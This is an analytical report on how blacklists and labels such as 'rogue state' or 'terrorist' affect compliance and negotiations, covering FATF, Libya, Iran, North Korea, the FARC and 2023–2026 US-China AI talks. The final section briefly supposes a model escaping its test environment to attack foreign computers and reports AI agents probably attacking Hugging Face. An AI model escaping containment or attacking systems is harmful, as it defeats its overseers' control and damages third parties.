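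The US State Department has graded other governments' efforts against human trafficking every year since 2001. Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons found in 2015 that governments with poor grades became more likely to make trafficking a crime. They think social pressure explains much of the effect, because grades let everyone compare a country with its neighbours. According to Terman and Voeten, the influence of such grades depends on the grader's status and credibility.

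However, a government with the lowest grade can also lose some American aid, so shame may not be the main reason for the new laws. Snyder (2019) is sceptical of ratings and rankings that rely on shame, and calls the social science support for using them "at best tenuous". The trafficking grades still suggest that a list can influence laws without a multilateral body behind it, at least when the grader is as powerful as the United States.

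### Laws on paper

Governments can pass a law to get off a list and then not enforce it. Nershi (2024), in *Estimating Money Laundering's Costs*, notes that FATF's listings led almost every country to adopt its standards, but adopting a standard does not ensure that firms follow it. In field experiments, Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as suspicious customers and asked firms around the world for services that international standards restrict. Many firms were willing to help, including firms in the rich countries that lead FATF. Mentioning FATF in the request did not significantly change how many firms complied with the standards.

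The tax lists had a similar weakness. Under a revised OECD standard in 2009, a haven could get off the list by signing twelve agreements to exchange information, and some havens signed these with one another. This met the published condition but did little for the countries losing tax revenue.

Paper compliance may also explain some of the apparent advantage of official lists over shaming, because researchers judge lists by an easier test. Studies of lists usually count new laws as success, whereas Hafner-Burton's less encouraging results for shaming concern torture and killing. Her results for political rights, which a government can improve partly through legislation, look more like the results for lists. Since 2013, FATF has assessed whether laws work in practice as well as whether they exist, which should make it harder for a country to pass with laws alone.

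A government or certification scheme that listed AI developers for having no safety framework would encourage the same kind of compliance on paper only. A list that required outside testing would avoid this, but it would first need the developers' cooperation.

### Lists and denunciation compared

| | Who decides | How a country clears its name | Possible material cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rights criticism | Campaigners, journalists, other governments | Usually no set conditions | Up to other governments |
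| FATF grey list | Member governments, after an expert review | Complete an agreed plan and pass an inspection | Extra checks by banks |
| OECD list of 2000 | OECD | Promise openness and exchange of tax information | Joint sanctions, threatened but never imposed |
| US trafficking grades | State Department | Earn a better grade in a later year | Loss of some American aid |

Governments changed their laws more readily in response to the three official lists than they stopped violent abuses in response to human rights criticism. The lists' exit routes, which O'Sullivan complained the word "rogue" did not offer, may explain the difference. But the lists also differ from human rights criticism in what they demand and in what the target might lose by complying. A fair election or an end to torture might threaten a ruler's hold on power, which a banking law rarely does. No study has compared two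 otherwise similar lists, one with an exit route and one without.

It is also hard to rule out economic pressure in cases where blacklisting appears to have worked. Nauru reluctantly complied after FATF listed it, but unlike most listed countries, it also faced an American embargo. Hafner-Burton's results on human rights criticism were similar when she controlled for economic sanctions, so sanctions do not seem to explain them. But her study cannot show whether shame, fear of losing aid or domestic pressure caused the small improvements in political rights.

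FATF told Iran how to get off its blacklist, but Iran did not meet the conditions in time. Iran's government agreed to an action plan in 2016, and FATF suspended its call for restrictions on Iranian banks. Hardliners then held up treaties that the plan required, partly because they feared the treaties would expose Iran's funding of groups such as Hezbollah, and FATF renewed the call in February 2020. The United States had meanwhile restored its own sanctions in 2018, which would have kept most foreign banks away whatever FATF decided. A target has little reason to meet published conditions if another government will keep punishing it afterwards.

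## Negotiations with states that had been labelled

Iran's dispute with FATF was about banking laws, but in arms talks a labelled government may have to give up weapons that protect it, so it needs more confidence that the other side will keep its word. The United States has nonetheless reached arms agreements of some kind with the Soviet Union, Libya, Iran and North Korea, all of which its leaders had publicly condemned. Colombia also reached a disarmament agreement with the Revolutionary Armed Forces of Colombia (FARC), a guerrilla army on American and European terrorist lists. None of these cases involves AI.

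| Talks | Label | What the labeller wanted | Mediator | Check on compliance | What the target got | Did the deal last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, to 1987 | "Evil empire" | Fewer missiles | None | Inspectors from each side | American missile cuts | Until 2019 |
| Libya, 1999–2003 | "Rogue state" | Changed conduct, after years of seeking regime change | Britain and others | American, British and UN inspectors | Sanctions relief, diplomatic ties | Yes, but NATO bombed Libya in 2011 |
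| Iran, to 2015 | "Axis of evil" | Limits on nuclear work | Oman, then the EU | UN inspectors | Sanctions relief | US left in 2018 |
| Iran, 2026 | Same, plus terrorism listing | An end to the war, then nuclear limits | Pakistan, Qatar | Nuclear terms left for later | Promised sanctions waivers | Soon broke down |
| North Korea, 1994 | "Outlaw" state | Frozen reactors | Jimmy Carter | UN inspectors | Fuel oil, promised reactors | Until 2002 |
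| North Korea, 2018–2019 | Sponsor of terrorism | Nuclear disarmament | South Korea | None agreed | Summits, fewer military exercises | No detailed deal |
| FARC, 2012–2016 | "Terrorists" | An end to the war | Norway, Cuba | UN mission | A legal party, seats in Congress | Mostly |

### The Soviet Union

President Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in March 1983. American and Soviet negotiators had been discussing medium-range nuclear missiles in Geneva since 1981, and the talks continued for another eight months. The Soviet side walked out that November, as new American missiles reached Western Europe. The timing suggests that the missiles contributed more to the walkout than Reagan's remark did.

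Talks resumed in March 1985, the month Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. In December 1987 he and Reagan signed a treaty that banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles, about two-thirds of them Soviet, and let each other's inspectors visit their bases and watch the gates of a missile plant. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew, accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile.

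Reagan softened his tone in January 1984 but did not disown the label until May 1988, when he said in Moscow that he had been talking about "another time, another era". A government can therefore sign a major agreement before taking back what it said about the other side. But the Soviet Union was a superpower with its own bloc of allies. It kept thousands of other nuclear weapons, so its leaders could give up one class of missile without fearing an invasion. In Link and Phelan's terms, Washington lacked the power to turn its label into a stigma.

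### Libya

Libya was far weaker, and the United States tried harder to isolate it. The fullest account of how that effort ended is Jentleson and Whytock's *Who “Won” Libya?* (winter 2005–06), which divides American policy into three phases.

In the first, from 1981 to 1988, the Reagan administration banned Libyan oil and in April 1986 bombed military sites and the family compound of Libya's leader, Muammar Qaddafi. It publicly demanded a change of policy, but Jentleson and Whytock conclude that it wanted Qaddafi gone. The bombing strengthened him against his rivals at home, and Libya responded with more terrorism. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, and killed 270 people.

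In the second phase, the United States dropped its aim of overthrowing Qaddafi and demanded that he hand over two suspects, compensate the families and give up terrorism. The UN imposed sanctions in 1992. Libya then supported less terrorism, but in 1995 it decided to revive its nuclear programme.

Libya also secretly approached Washington twice in early 1992, through a former official and through Gary Hart, a former senator. The State Department told Hart that it would not talk until Libya surrendered the suspects. The families of the Lockerbie victims had great influence in Congress and opposed any compromise, which raised K, the political penalty for dealing with the target in the engagement calculation. But they were angry about the bombing, and would probably have been just as angry if nobody had called Libya a rogue.

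The third phase began when Britain and the United States agreed to a trial in the Netherlands. Qaddafi feared that the trial was a step towards removing him. He handed over the suspects in April 1999, only after the UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, and Nelson Mandela had reassured him. American, British and Libyan officials began secret talks the next month. Secrecy kept K low, but the Americans suspended the talks in 2000 because they feared a leak during the presidential campaign.

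The talks resumed under President George W. Bush. In August 2003 Libya agreed to pay the families $2.7 billion, and in December it promised to give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and admit inspectors. Each large concession brought relief from sanctions. The UN suspended its sanctions when the suspects arrived for trial and ended them after the settlement, and the United States began to lift its own in 2004.

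Bush left Libya out of the "axis of evil" in his speech of January 2002. According to a confidential source of Jentleson and Whytock's, John Bolton, then an under secretary of state, wanted it included, but British officials persuaded the Americans to leave it out so as not to undermine the talks. Other accounts say that Bush's staff first meant the phrase for Iraq alone and added Iran and North Korea later, so the British may have had little to do with Libya's omission. Bolton publicly called Libya a "rogue state" in May 2002 and the talks continued, but a speech by an under secretary is a much milder test than a speech by the president.

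### Iran

Iran did appear in Bush's speech, at a time when it was helping the United States. After the September 2001 attacks, American and Iranian diplomats had worked together on a new government for Afghanistan. Ryan Crocker, one of the American diplomats, later told the *New Yorker* that the speech had wrecked a promising relationship. This is probably the most direct testimony that a label blocked cooperation. But James Dobbins, the American envoy for Afghanistan, recalled that Iranian officials offered to help train the new Afghan army in March 2002, weeks after the speech, and that nobody in Washington took up the offer. If he is right, the label had not ended Iran's willingness to cooperate, and much of the reluctance was on the American side.

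In 2013 President Obama told the UN that the United States was not seeking regime change in Iran. By then, American and Iranian officials had begun meeting secretly in Oman. The July 2015 agreement, which five other powers joined, required Iran to ship out or dilute about 98 per cent of its enriched uranium, remove about two-thirds of its centrifuges (the machines that enrich it) and accept intrusive inspections. In return, the other parties lifted their nuclear sanctions. Iran remained on the American list of state sponsors of terrorism throughout, so the deal did not depend on removing that label.

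The label may have made the deal easier to break by adding to opposition in the Senate. Obama could not have won the two-thirds majority that a treaty needs there, so he made a political agreement that a successor could abandon alone. President Trump did so in May 2018, although UN inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Senators who opposed the deal also had objections unrelated to Iran's reputation, such as the expiry dates on some of the limits and the lack of any limit on missiles. The survey experiment on cooperating with Iran suggests that harsh language increases opposition to a deal, but it does not show how large the effect would be in the Senate.

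Iran kept to the limits for another year and then began to exceed them. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, which is fairly close to the level used in weapons.

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran. A ceasefire followed in April, and in June Pakistan and Qatar helped broker a memorandum. According to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026), the draft required Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium, and waived American sanctions without permanently ending them. According to Arab News' *The interim US-Iran deal leaves the fate of Tehran’s nuclear program* (2026), the memorandum left the rest of the nuclear programme to two months of further talks.

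Those two months passed without a final deal. In late August Press TV's *Islamabad MoU* (2026) called the American signature "hollow from the start", a predictable view from an Iranian state broadcaster, but one that also reflects the experience of 2018. The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026) reports that talks were still stuck on 1 December. Iran wanted the United States to lift its blockade of Iranian ports and end the war on all fronts before it would restore normal shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. The United States wanted guarantees for ships. According to Arab News' *Iran says Pakistan, Qatar still relaying proposals to US*, it also insisted on discussing the nuclear programme from the start, while Iran would discuss it only after its own conditions had been met.

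The United States and Iran have just been at war, so they have reason to distrust each other even without a label. Trump has tried to offer some reassurance. Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп має намір укласти з Іраном безстрокову угоду* reported that he said in November that regime change in Iran did not interest him now and that he wanted a permanent deal that would still hold under future presidents. Iranian officials might reasonably doubt this, because "now" leaves room for him to change his mind and because he withdrew from the last deal.

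### North Korea

The Agreed Framework of 1994 followed former president Jimmy Carter's visit to Pyongyang. North Korea froze its plutonium reactors, and UN inspectors monitored the freeze. The United States promised 500,000 tons of fuel oil a year and two new reactors less suited to making bombs. The freeze held for eight years, although the new reactors fell far behind schedule and North Korea secretly worked on enriching uranium.

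The framework collapsed within a year of the "axis of evil" speech. The immediate cause was the enrichment, which American officials raised with North Korea in October 2002. The United States and its partners stopped the oil shipments, and North Korea expelled the inspectors and announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The speech may have made both sides less willing to save the deal, but the cheating had begun before it.

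Even then, North Korea offered to talk. Jentleson and Whytock report that in November 2002 its leader, Kim Jong-il, sent Bush a message through two prominent Americans, asking for recognition of North Korea's sovereignty and an assurance against attack. In January 2005 the new secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, called North Korea an "outpost of tyranny", but she later called it "a sovereign state". Jentleson and Whytock consider this change of language a key to restarting talks that July after a gap of more than a year.

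In September 2005 North Korea agreed in principle to give up its nuclear weapons, and the United States declared it had no intention of attacking. Within days the two countries were arguing about when North Korea would get a new reactor. Thirteen months after the agreement, North Korea tested its first nuclear device. Softer language had apparently helped restart the talks, but the two sides still disagreed about who should act first.

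Trump's harsh language about North Korea did not stop him from negotiating with it. In September 2017 he threatened to "totally destroy" the country, and in November he put it back on the list of state sponsors of terrorism. Seven months later he met Kim Jong Un in Singapore, where they signed a short statement that promised security guarantees and "complete denuclearization" without defining either. At their second summit, in Hanoi in February 2019, Kim offered to close his main nuclear complex if the UN lifted its most damaging sanctions. Trump wanted more in return for lifting them, and they left without a deal.

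North Korea has since written its nuclear status into its constitution. In September 2025 Kim said he had good memories of Trump and would talk if Washington stopped demanding that he disarm. That would require a change in US policy, which is a much larger concession than changing how the United States described him.

### The FARC and the "linguistic ceasefire"

The FARC fought the Colombian state from the 1960s and financed itself partly through kidnapping and drugs. The United States listed it as a terrorist organisation in 1997, but the listing had little effect at first. From 1999 to 2002 the Colombian government negotiated with it in a demilitarised zone the size of Switzerland, and foreign dignitaries visited.

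According to Haspeslagh's *What happens to the 'terrorists'?* (2024), the label began to matter after the attacks of September 2001, when it put the FARC in the same category as al-Qaida. The EU listed the FARC in 2002, and President Álvaro Uribe built his strategy on treating it as a terrorist gang. As in Link's experiment on former mental patients, the stereotype seems to have caused the damage, because the meaning of "terrorist" had changed while the FARC's place on the American list had not.

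The listing also affected third parties. Haspeslagh (2013), writing as a practitioner in *Listing terrorists*, says that listing makes it harder for outsiders to reach armed groups and win their trust. According to a Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) note on her later book, travel bans, financial restrictions and a stronger moral barrier against talking to such groups left far fewer mediators available to Colombia.

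In that book, *Proscribing peace*, Haspeslagh argues that the two sides needed a "linguistic ceasefire" before they could negotiate. In such a ceasefire, the government acknowledges that there is an armed conflict, stops calling its opponent terrorist, and separates the act from the actor, so that it can condemn a bombing without defining the group by it. A government tried this approach here, and O'Sullivan had earlier proposed something similar for "rogue" behaviour.

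Juan Manuel Santos, who succeeded Uribe in 2010, publicly acknowledged the armed conflict the following year. Formal talks in Havana opened in October 2012, after a year and a half of discreet contacts and six months of secret talks (Haspeslagh 2015, *What next for the peace negotiation*). The government and the FARC signed a peace agreement in 2016. The EU took the FARC off its terrorist list in 2017 and the United States did so in 2021, years after the government had changed its language.

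Members of the FARC told Haspeslagh that they had always been a political movement and that the word "terrorist" was meant to hide this. She concludes that they entered the talks largely to recover that political identity. Dropping the word was therefore a concession that the FARC valued and that required no money or territory from Santos, although it angered Uribe's supporters.

The evidence for the linguistic ceasefire is extensive but hard to interpret. *The effect of proscription on pre-negotiation* (Haspeslagh, 2018) draws on more than fifty interviews and twenty years of statements, but compares only two rounds of talks. The first round failed before the label hardened, and the second succeeded after years of harsh labelling. In between, the FARC lost many of its fighters to an offensive partly funded by the United States, and the army killed the FARC's leader in November 2011, during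 the secret contacts. Santos may also have changed his language because he had already decided to negotiate. In that case, the new language signalled his intentions, which could still have helped the FARC judge whether he was serious.

Keeping a label in place after a deal is signed can also obstruct the deal. The United States delisted the FARC five years after the agreement was signed. Secretary of State Antony Blinken said, in a statement quoted by Rise to Peace, that this would let the United States work with demobilised combatants and so better support the agreement. Until then, the listing had hampered an agreement that the US government supported.

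The peace has mostly held, but a Colombian tribunal counted 271 former guerrillas killed between the signing and April 2021. Haspeslagh thinks the old label helps the killers justify themselves, though she accepts that there are other causes. Diaz, Staples and colleagues (2021) note that some leaders gave up on the agreement, including the guerrillas' former chief negotiator, Iván Márquez, who called for rearmament.

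### Changing conduct or changing the regime

Jentleson and Whytock argue that pressure on a state works when the demands are in proportion to the means available (proportionality), the target can count on a reward for each concession (reciprocity), and it believes that refusing will hurt it (credibility). A demand for regime change usually fails the first condition, because a ruler has little reason to negotiate his own removal. The target's internal politics also matter, because powerful groups pass the outside pressure on to the ruler if they would gain from a deal and block it if they would lose.

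Jentleson and Whytock's argument explains Libya well, as expected, since they developed it from that case. Reagan's policy had credibility without the other two conditions, and it failed. The argument also fits the 1987 missile treaty and the 2015 Iran deal. The Hanoi summit fits less well, because Trump had promised not to threaten Kim's rule and still got no agreement. Jentleson and Whytock could reply that the two leaders never agreed on a fair exchange, which is probably true, but any failed negotiation can be described that way. Their argument also deals mainly with how to reach an agreement rather than how to keep one. The Iran deal met their conditions but collapsed because the American government changed.

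Litwak puts even more weight on the difference between conduct and regime. In *Regime Change* (2007), he argued that Washington kept sending Iran and North Korea mixed messages about whether it wanted to change their conduct or their regimes, and that Libya disarmed because Bush was prepared to leave Qaddafi in power. A label like "rogue" adds to the confusion because it condemns the government itself. Obama's statement to the UN and Rice's "sovereign state" remark both came before progress, as Litwak would expect. But the Soviet case shows that it is not always necessary to clearly renounce regime change. A secret American directive of January 1983 made gradual change in the Soviet system a goal, and Gorbachev signed anyway, probably because his arsenal was a better guarantee than any American promise.

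In *The Logic of Positive Engagement* (2011), the political scientist Miroslav Nincic distinguished two ways that rewards can work. They can secure a particular concession, or they can gradually change what the target wants by strengthening people who benefit from good relations. Libya offers some support for both. The head of its national oil company said in 1999 that his engineers were searching junkyards for parts because American sanctions had cut off their suppliers. By then, officials who wanted foreign investment had won an argument with the hardliners. In Iran, Obama's supporters hoped that trade would strengthen the moderates, but sanctions relief lasted little more than two years. The second approach looks weak in North Korea, because few businesses there are independent of the state and its rulers have reason to fear foreign influence.

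### The case for pressure and isolation

Defenders of the Bush administration had a simpler explanation: Libya disarmed out of fear. Libya accepted civil liability for Lockerbie weeks before the invasion of Iraq and agreed to disarm six days after American soldiers captured Saddam Hussein. Vice President Dick Cheney called the agreement one of the great by-products of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan.

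Martin Indyk, who led the American side in the first secret talks, replied that Libya had offered to give up its weapons programmes in May 1999, long before either war. But Jentleson and Whytock's own chronology weakens this reply. Libya took delivery of two advanced centrifuges in September 2000 and had ordered 10,000 more. Around the end of 2001 it obtained the design of a nuclear weapon. Libya either did not mean its 1999 offer or was keeping the option of building a nuclear weapon. Qaddafi let American and British experts see his weapons sites only after the United States and its allies intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya in October 2003. Those who favour isolation can fairly say that the talks had given him four years to keep buying nuclear equipment.

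The other cases also involved pressure. New missiles in Europe preceded the 1987 INF Treaty, an oil embargo preceded the Iran deal, and military defeats preceded the FARC's return to negotiations.

However, pressure has a poor record when it offers no acceptable way out. Libya kept pursuing its weapons through two decades of American sanctions, partly because other countries still bought its oil. Italy's share of Libya's oil exports rose from 19 per cent in 1980 to 33 per cent in 1987. After 2018 the United States imposed harsher sanctions on Iran than before the deal, and Iran enriched more uranium. Sanctions may have helped to bring Kim to the summits, but they did not make him disarm.

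The other charge against engagement is that it rewards violators and so encourages more violations. North Korea is the best example. It took fuel oil for freezing one route to a bomb while secretly exploring another. Other governments could conclude that a weapons programme is worth starting because the Americans will pay to stop it. This is plausible, but it is hard to name a state that started a programme for that reason, and the prospect of years under sanctions must put governments off. Libya paid out billions before it got full relief from sanctions. The charge is stronger when the reward comes before anyone has checked the concession.

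Isolation and engagement also overlapped more in practice than in the debate. The FARC wanted to lose the terrorist label, which suggests that the label had given the government some leverage. But that leverage was useful only once Santos was willing to bargain over the label, which Uribe's supporters regarded as surrender.

### Libya's later fate

In March 2011, after an uprising began in Libya, the UN Security Council authorised force to protect civilians. Chivvis's *Toppling Qaddafi* describes an air campaign that struck some 6,000 targets and a bitter argument over how much the UN mandate allowed. The Belfer Center's *Lessons from Libya* argues that NATO aimed mainly to overthrow Qaddafi. Rebels killed him that October, less than eight years after he had agreed to disarm.

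Western governments could say that they were responding to Qaddafi's violence in 2011 and had never promised to protect him from his own people, but other labelled governments saw it differently. North Korea's foreign ministry said in March 2011 that Libya's disarmament had been a trick to make the country easier to invade. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, told Iranians that month that Qaddafi had packed up his nuclear equipment and handed it to the West, and that Iran had been wiser.

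In 2018, Bolton, who had tried to backtrack from the Libyan agreement in 2003 and was now Trump's national security adviser, proposed it as the model for North Korea. North Korea threatened to cancel the Singapore summit. Trump tried to reassure Kim that he would stay in power, but added that Libya's destruction was the likely model if they failed to reach a deal, which was a very poor way to promote disarmament.

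A government that wants to keep its weapons will welcome a respectable reason, so these statements don't prove that Libya changed anyone's decision. North Korea had tested two nuclear devices before the Libyan war began. Iran signed its deal four years after Qaddafi's death, though it kept thousands of centrifuges, whereas Libya had given up its entire nuclear program. Libya's fate probably made it harder to persuade governments to disarm completely and, by comparison, easier to persuade them to accept partial, reversible limits.

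If the same holds for AI, a labelled government should find it easier to accept outside testing of its models than to give up its most powerful systems, because it could stop the testing if the other side broke its word. This is only an analogy, and testing could reveal secrets, which stopping the tests would not undo.

### The label and the conflict behind it

The cases don't let us separate the effect of a label from that of the dispute that led to it. Between 1986 and 2003, US officials came to talk less about overthrowing Qaddafi, but the UN also imposed and lifted sanctions, Libya's economy declined, Islamist rebels threatened its government, and the United States invaded Iraq. Any of these could have influenced Qaddafi, and we can't observe what he would have done if only the language had changed.

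There are also only five targets, and they watched one another. North Korea's reading of American promises in 2018 depended partly on what had happened to Libya, so its case is not independent evidence. All five targets also did negotiate. If a label stops talks from ever starting, that case is missing from the list, which makes labels look less harmful than they are. Softer language can create the opposite bias and make labels look more harmful, because a government may soften its language only after deciding to talk, as Santos perhaps did.

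The best comparisons are between moments a few weeks or months apart, when the language changed but the dispute mostly did not. Bush's speech in January 2002 and Rice's statement in 2005 come closest to this. Crocker says the speech damaged a working relationship, and Jentleson and Whytock say the statement helped to restart one. These cases suggest that labels can affect whether and how soon officials meet, but they provide little evidence about the terms officials will accept, which were the problem in Hanoi and in the 2026 talks with Iran.

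## The United States, China and AI safety talks

Since 2023 the United States and China have agreed to talks on AI while repeatedly accusing each other of misconduct over it. Their record is therefore some of the only direct evidence on whether accusations keep officials from meeting or limit what they will agree to.

The talks between the United States and China are an imperfect test of norm-violator labels, because American officials have seldom said that China broke an AI safety norm. They have mostly accused Chinese companies of theft or described China as a rival that must not win. The most formal American label is "foreign adversary", which Commerce Department rules have applied to China since January 2021, along with Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia. Because that label has not changed, it cannot explain why the two governments talked in some years and not in others.

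| When | Accusations and restrictions | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Oct–Nov 2023 | US tightens limits on chip sales; Biden calls Xi a dictator | Both endorse the Bletchley Declaration; Biden and Xi agree to hold AI talks |
| May 2024 | Biden raises tariffs on Chinese chips and electric cars | First official AI talks, in Geneva |
| Nov–Dec 2024 | US restricts more chips; China bans exports of three metals to the US | Biden and Xi affirm human control over the use of nuclear weapons |
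| 2025 | US blacklists the AI company Zhipu | No official AI talks |
| Spring 2026 | White House memo alleges "industrial-scale" theft of AI | Trump and Xi agree to open an AI dialogue |
| Sept 2026 | US Treasury secretary warns against a Chinese victory in AI | First session of the dialogue; agreement on an incident channel |
| Nov 2026 | US limits remote access to chips; Treasury secretary calls Chinese models "dangerous" | Trump and Xi back human control of military AI |

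### Geneva and Lima

American restrictions came before the talks. In October 2022 the Commerce Department barred the sale of the most advanced AI chips to China, and a year later it closed some of the gaps in that rule. Two weeks after that, the United States and China both endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, a general statement by 28 countries and the EU about the risks of advanced AI.

On 15 November 2023, Presidents Biden and Xi met near San Francisco and agreed to hold talks on AI. Within hours, a reporter asked Biden whether he would still call Xi a dictator, and he said he would. China's foreign ministry condemned the remark, but the talks still took place in Geneva the following May. China has been readier to break off talks over actions than over labels. In July 2024 it suspended nuclear arms control talks in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan.

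The Geneva meeting achieved little. The Americans said they had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch, because the United States sent technical experts while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, Beijing saw the talks partly as a way to stabilise the wider relationship, as climate talks had done, while Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing risk. Accusations may have made the meeting less productive, but these two delegations would probably have achieved little without them.

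The two governments did better at the United Nations in 2024, where each co-sponsored the other's resolution on AI. In Lima on 16 November, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was one sentence long and included no way to verify compliance. Just over two weeks later, the United States restricted exports of memory chips used in AI systems, and China responded the next day by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Neither government withdrew its statement on nuclear weapons.

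Xiao (2026) points out in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that no official AI talks took place for more than two years after Geneva. The change of president in Washington seems a better explanation for this than any accusation. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) quotes a man who urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue and found that it did not seem particularly interested.

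In May 2024 the Beijing developer Zhipu signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary promises that AI companies made at a summit in Seoul. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department put Zhipu on the Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign organisations, for helping to modernise China's armed forces. Zhipu said the decision had no factual basis. The listing did not concern AI safety, so it was not a punishment for signing. But other Chinese companies could reasonably conclude that signing such promises would not earn them better treatment from the US government.

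### The copying charge and the May agreement

The main American accusation of 2026 was about distillation, in which a developer trains one AI model on another's answers to a large number of questions. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but doing it secretly with a competitor's model can save years of research. In February 2026 Anthropic, an American developer, accused three Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax) of copying its models' abilities through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, then alleged in a memo that Chinese "entities" were running "industrial-scale" operations to take advanced AI from American developers, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026).

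Anthropic also presented the copying as a safety problem, because a copied model may lack the original's safeguards, but the charge is essentially one of theft. It was aimed at "entities" rather than directly at the Chinese government, which may have made it easier for Beijing to keep talking without seeming to admit anything.

The United States made other accusations in the same weeks. Axios reports that it sanctioned three Chinese firms over satellite images that had helped Iran strike American forces, and that two days before Trump landed in Beijing, prosecutors unsealed charges against a Californian mayor for acting as an illegal Chinese agent. The summit went ahead, and on 19 May China confirmed that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on AI, according to South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026).

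The technology had changed since 2025. Officials said that Mythos, a powerful new Anthropic model, had alarmed both governments and prompted quiet discussions before the summit about an emergency channel. The White House had shown no interest in talks but therefore began to want them, without first withdrawing its accusations. This fits the earlier suggestion that a label does the least damage when the labeller needs the target's cooperation.

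CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* notes that neither government's account of the summit explicitly mentioned their competition over technology. This omission may have helped cooperation, since the penalty for dealing with an accused government depends on people at home noticing.

### The incident channel

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, has been a leading critic of Chinese AI and a leading negotiator with China about it. In June 2026 he said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In early September he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). In the same period he was preparing an agreement with Chinese officials on a channel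 for AI incidents.

*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported on 24 September that the first session of the dialogue had taken place. Trump and Xi met in Washington that week. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that they agreed on the incident channel and on a further exchange in November, under the American name "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that he did not want to open its AI to China.

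The agreement left most practical questions open. The Greek technology site InfoCom (2026) noted that the White House gave no starting date for the channel and did not say which incidents would justify using it or what information each side would share.

Bessent gave a little more detail on 10 November in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations. According to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), which summarises the text the Treasury released, he expected three things from the dialogue: an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before release, an exchange on keeping human judgement in command, and a direct channel for either country to alert the other promptly to serious incidents involving its models. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports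 that he also said nobody should have illusions about the differences between the two countries.

Accusations could damage such a channel. If a Chinese company's model broke out of its test environment and started attacking foreign computers, a quick warning would help the United States defend itself and make it less likely to mistake the accident for a deliberate attack. But if American officials then publicly cited the warning as proof that Chinese models are unsafe, Chinese officials would hesitate to send another. The survey experiment in Japan, in which a country gained support by denouncing its opponent, suggests that American officials would be strongly tempted to make the accusation.

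A communication channel can also fail when the two sides most need it, because one of them may refuse to use it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a balloon that it accused China of using to spy, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. His ministry said that Washington had not created the right atmosphere. The shootdown probably offended Beijing at least as much as the accusation did.

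### The Shenzhen summit

On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met again, the Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The meeting took place as planned during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the Chinese government's account, reports that Xi said the two countries should work together against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The account mentions neither the dialogue nor the incident channel by name.

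Bessent told CNBC the next day that the two presidents had agreed that AI should not launch major military operations on its own. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that nobody explained what these would be, when officials would negotiate them or how they would apply. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither side had said how human control would work.

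In the same CNBC interview, Bessent called Chinese models "dangerous" and said any AI-based attack came from them (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). That was untrue, since OpenAI had acknowledged that its own agents probably carried out the July attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Bessent saw no conflict between the accusation and the agreement, and said keeping a human involved in major military operations had nothing to do with competition.

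### How China has answered

China has usually responded with stigma rejection, which means denying the charge without disputing the norm. Zhipu did this in its statement, as did China's foreign ministry in November when it dismissed spying allegations connected with the American chipmaker Nvidia as "groundless" and "a smear". Xi meanwhile endorsed human control of AI in much the same terms as the Americans, but nobody had accused China of breaking that norm, so endorsing it required no admission.

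China has also disputed the United States' right to judge it. When the United States sanctioned Chinese refineries in 2026 for buying Iranian oil, China ordered companies not to comply, much as Canada and the EU had done over the American embargo on Cuba. China has objected to American chip controls since they began. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and commentators said the United States wanted talks because it feared losing the AI race, and that they expected it to tighten its controls further.

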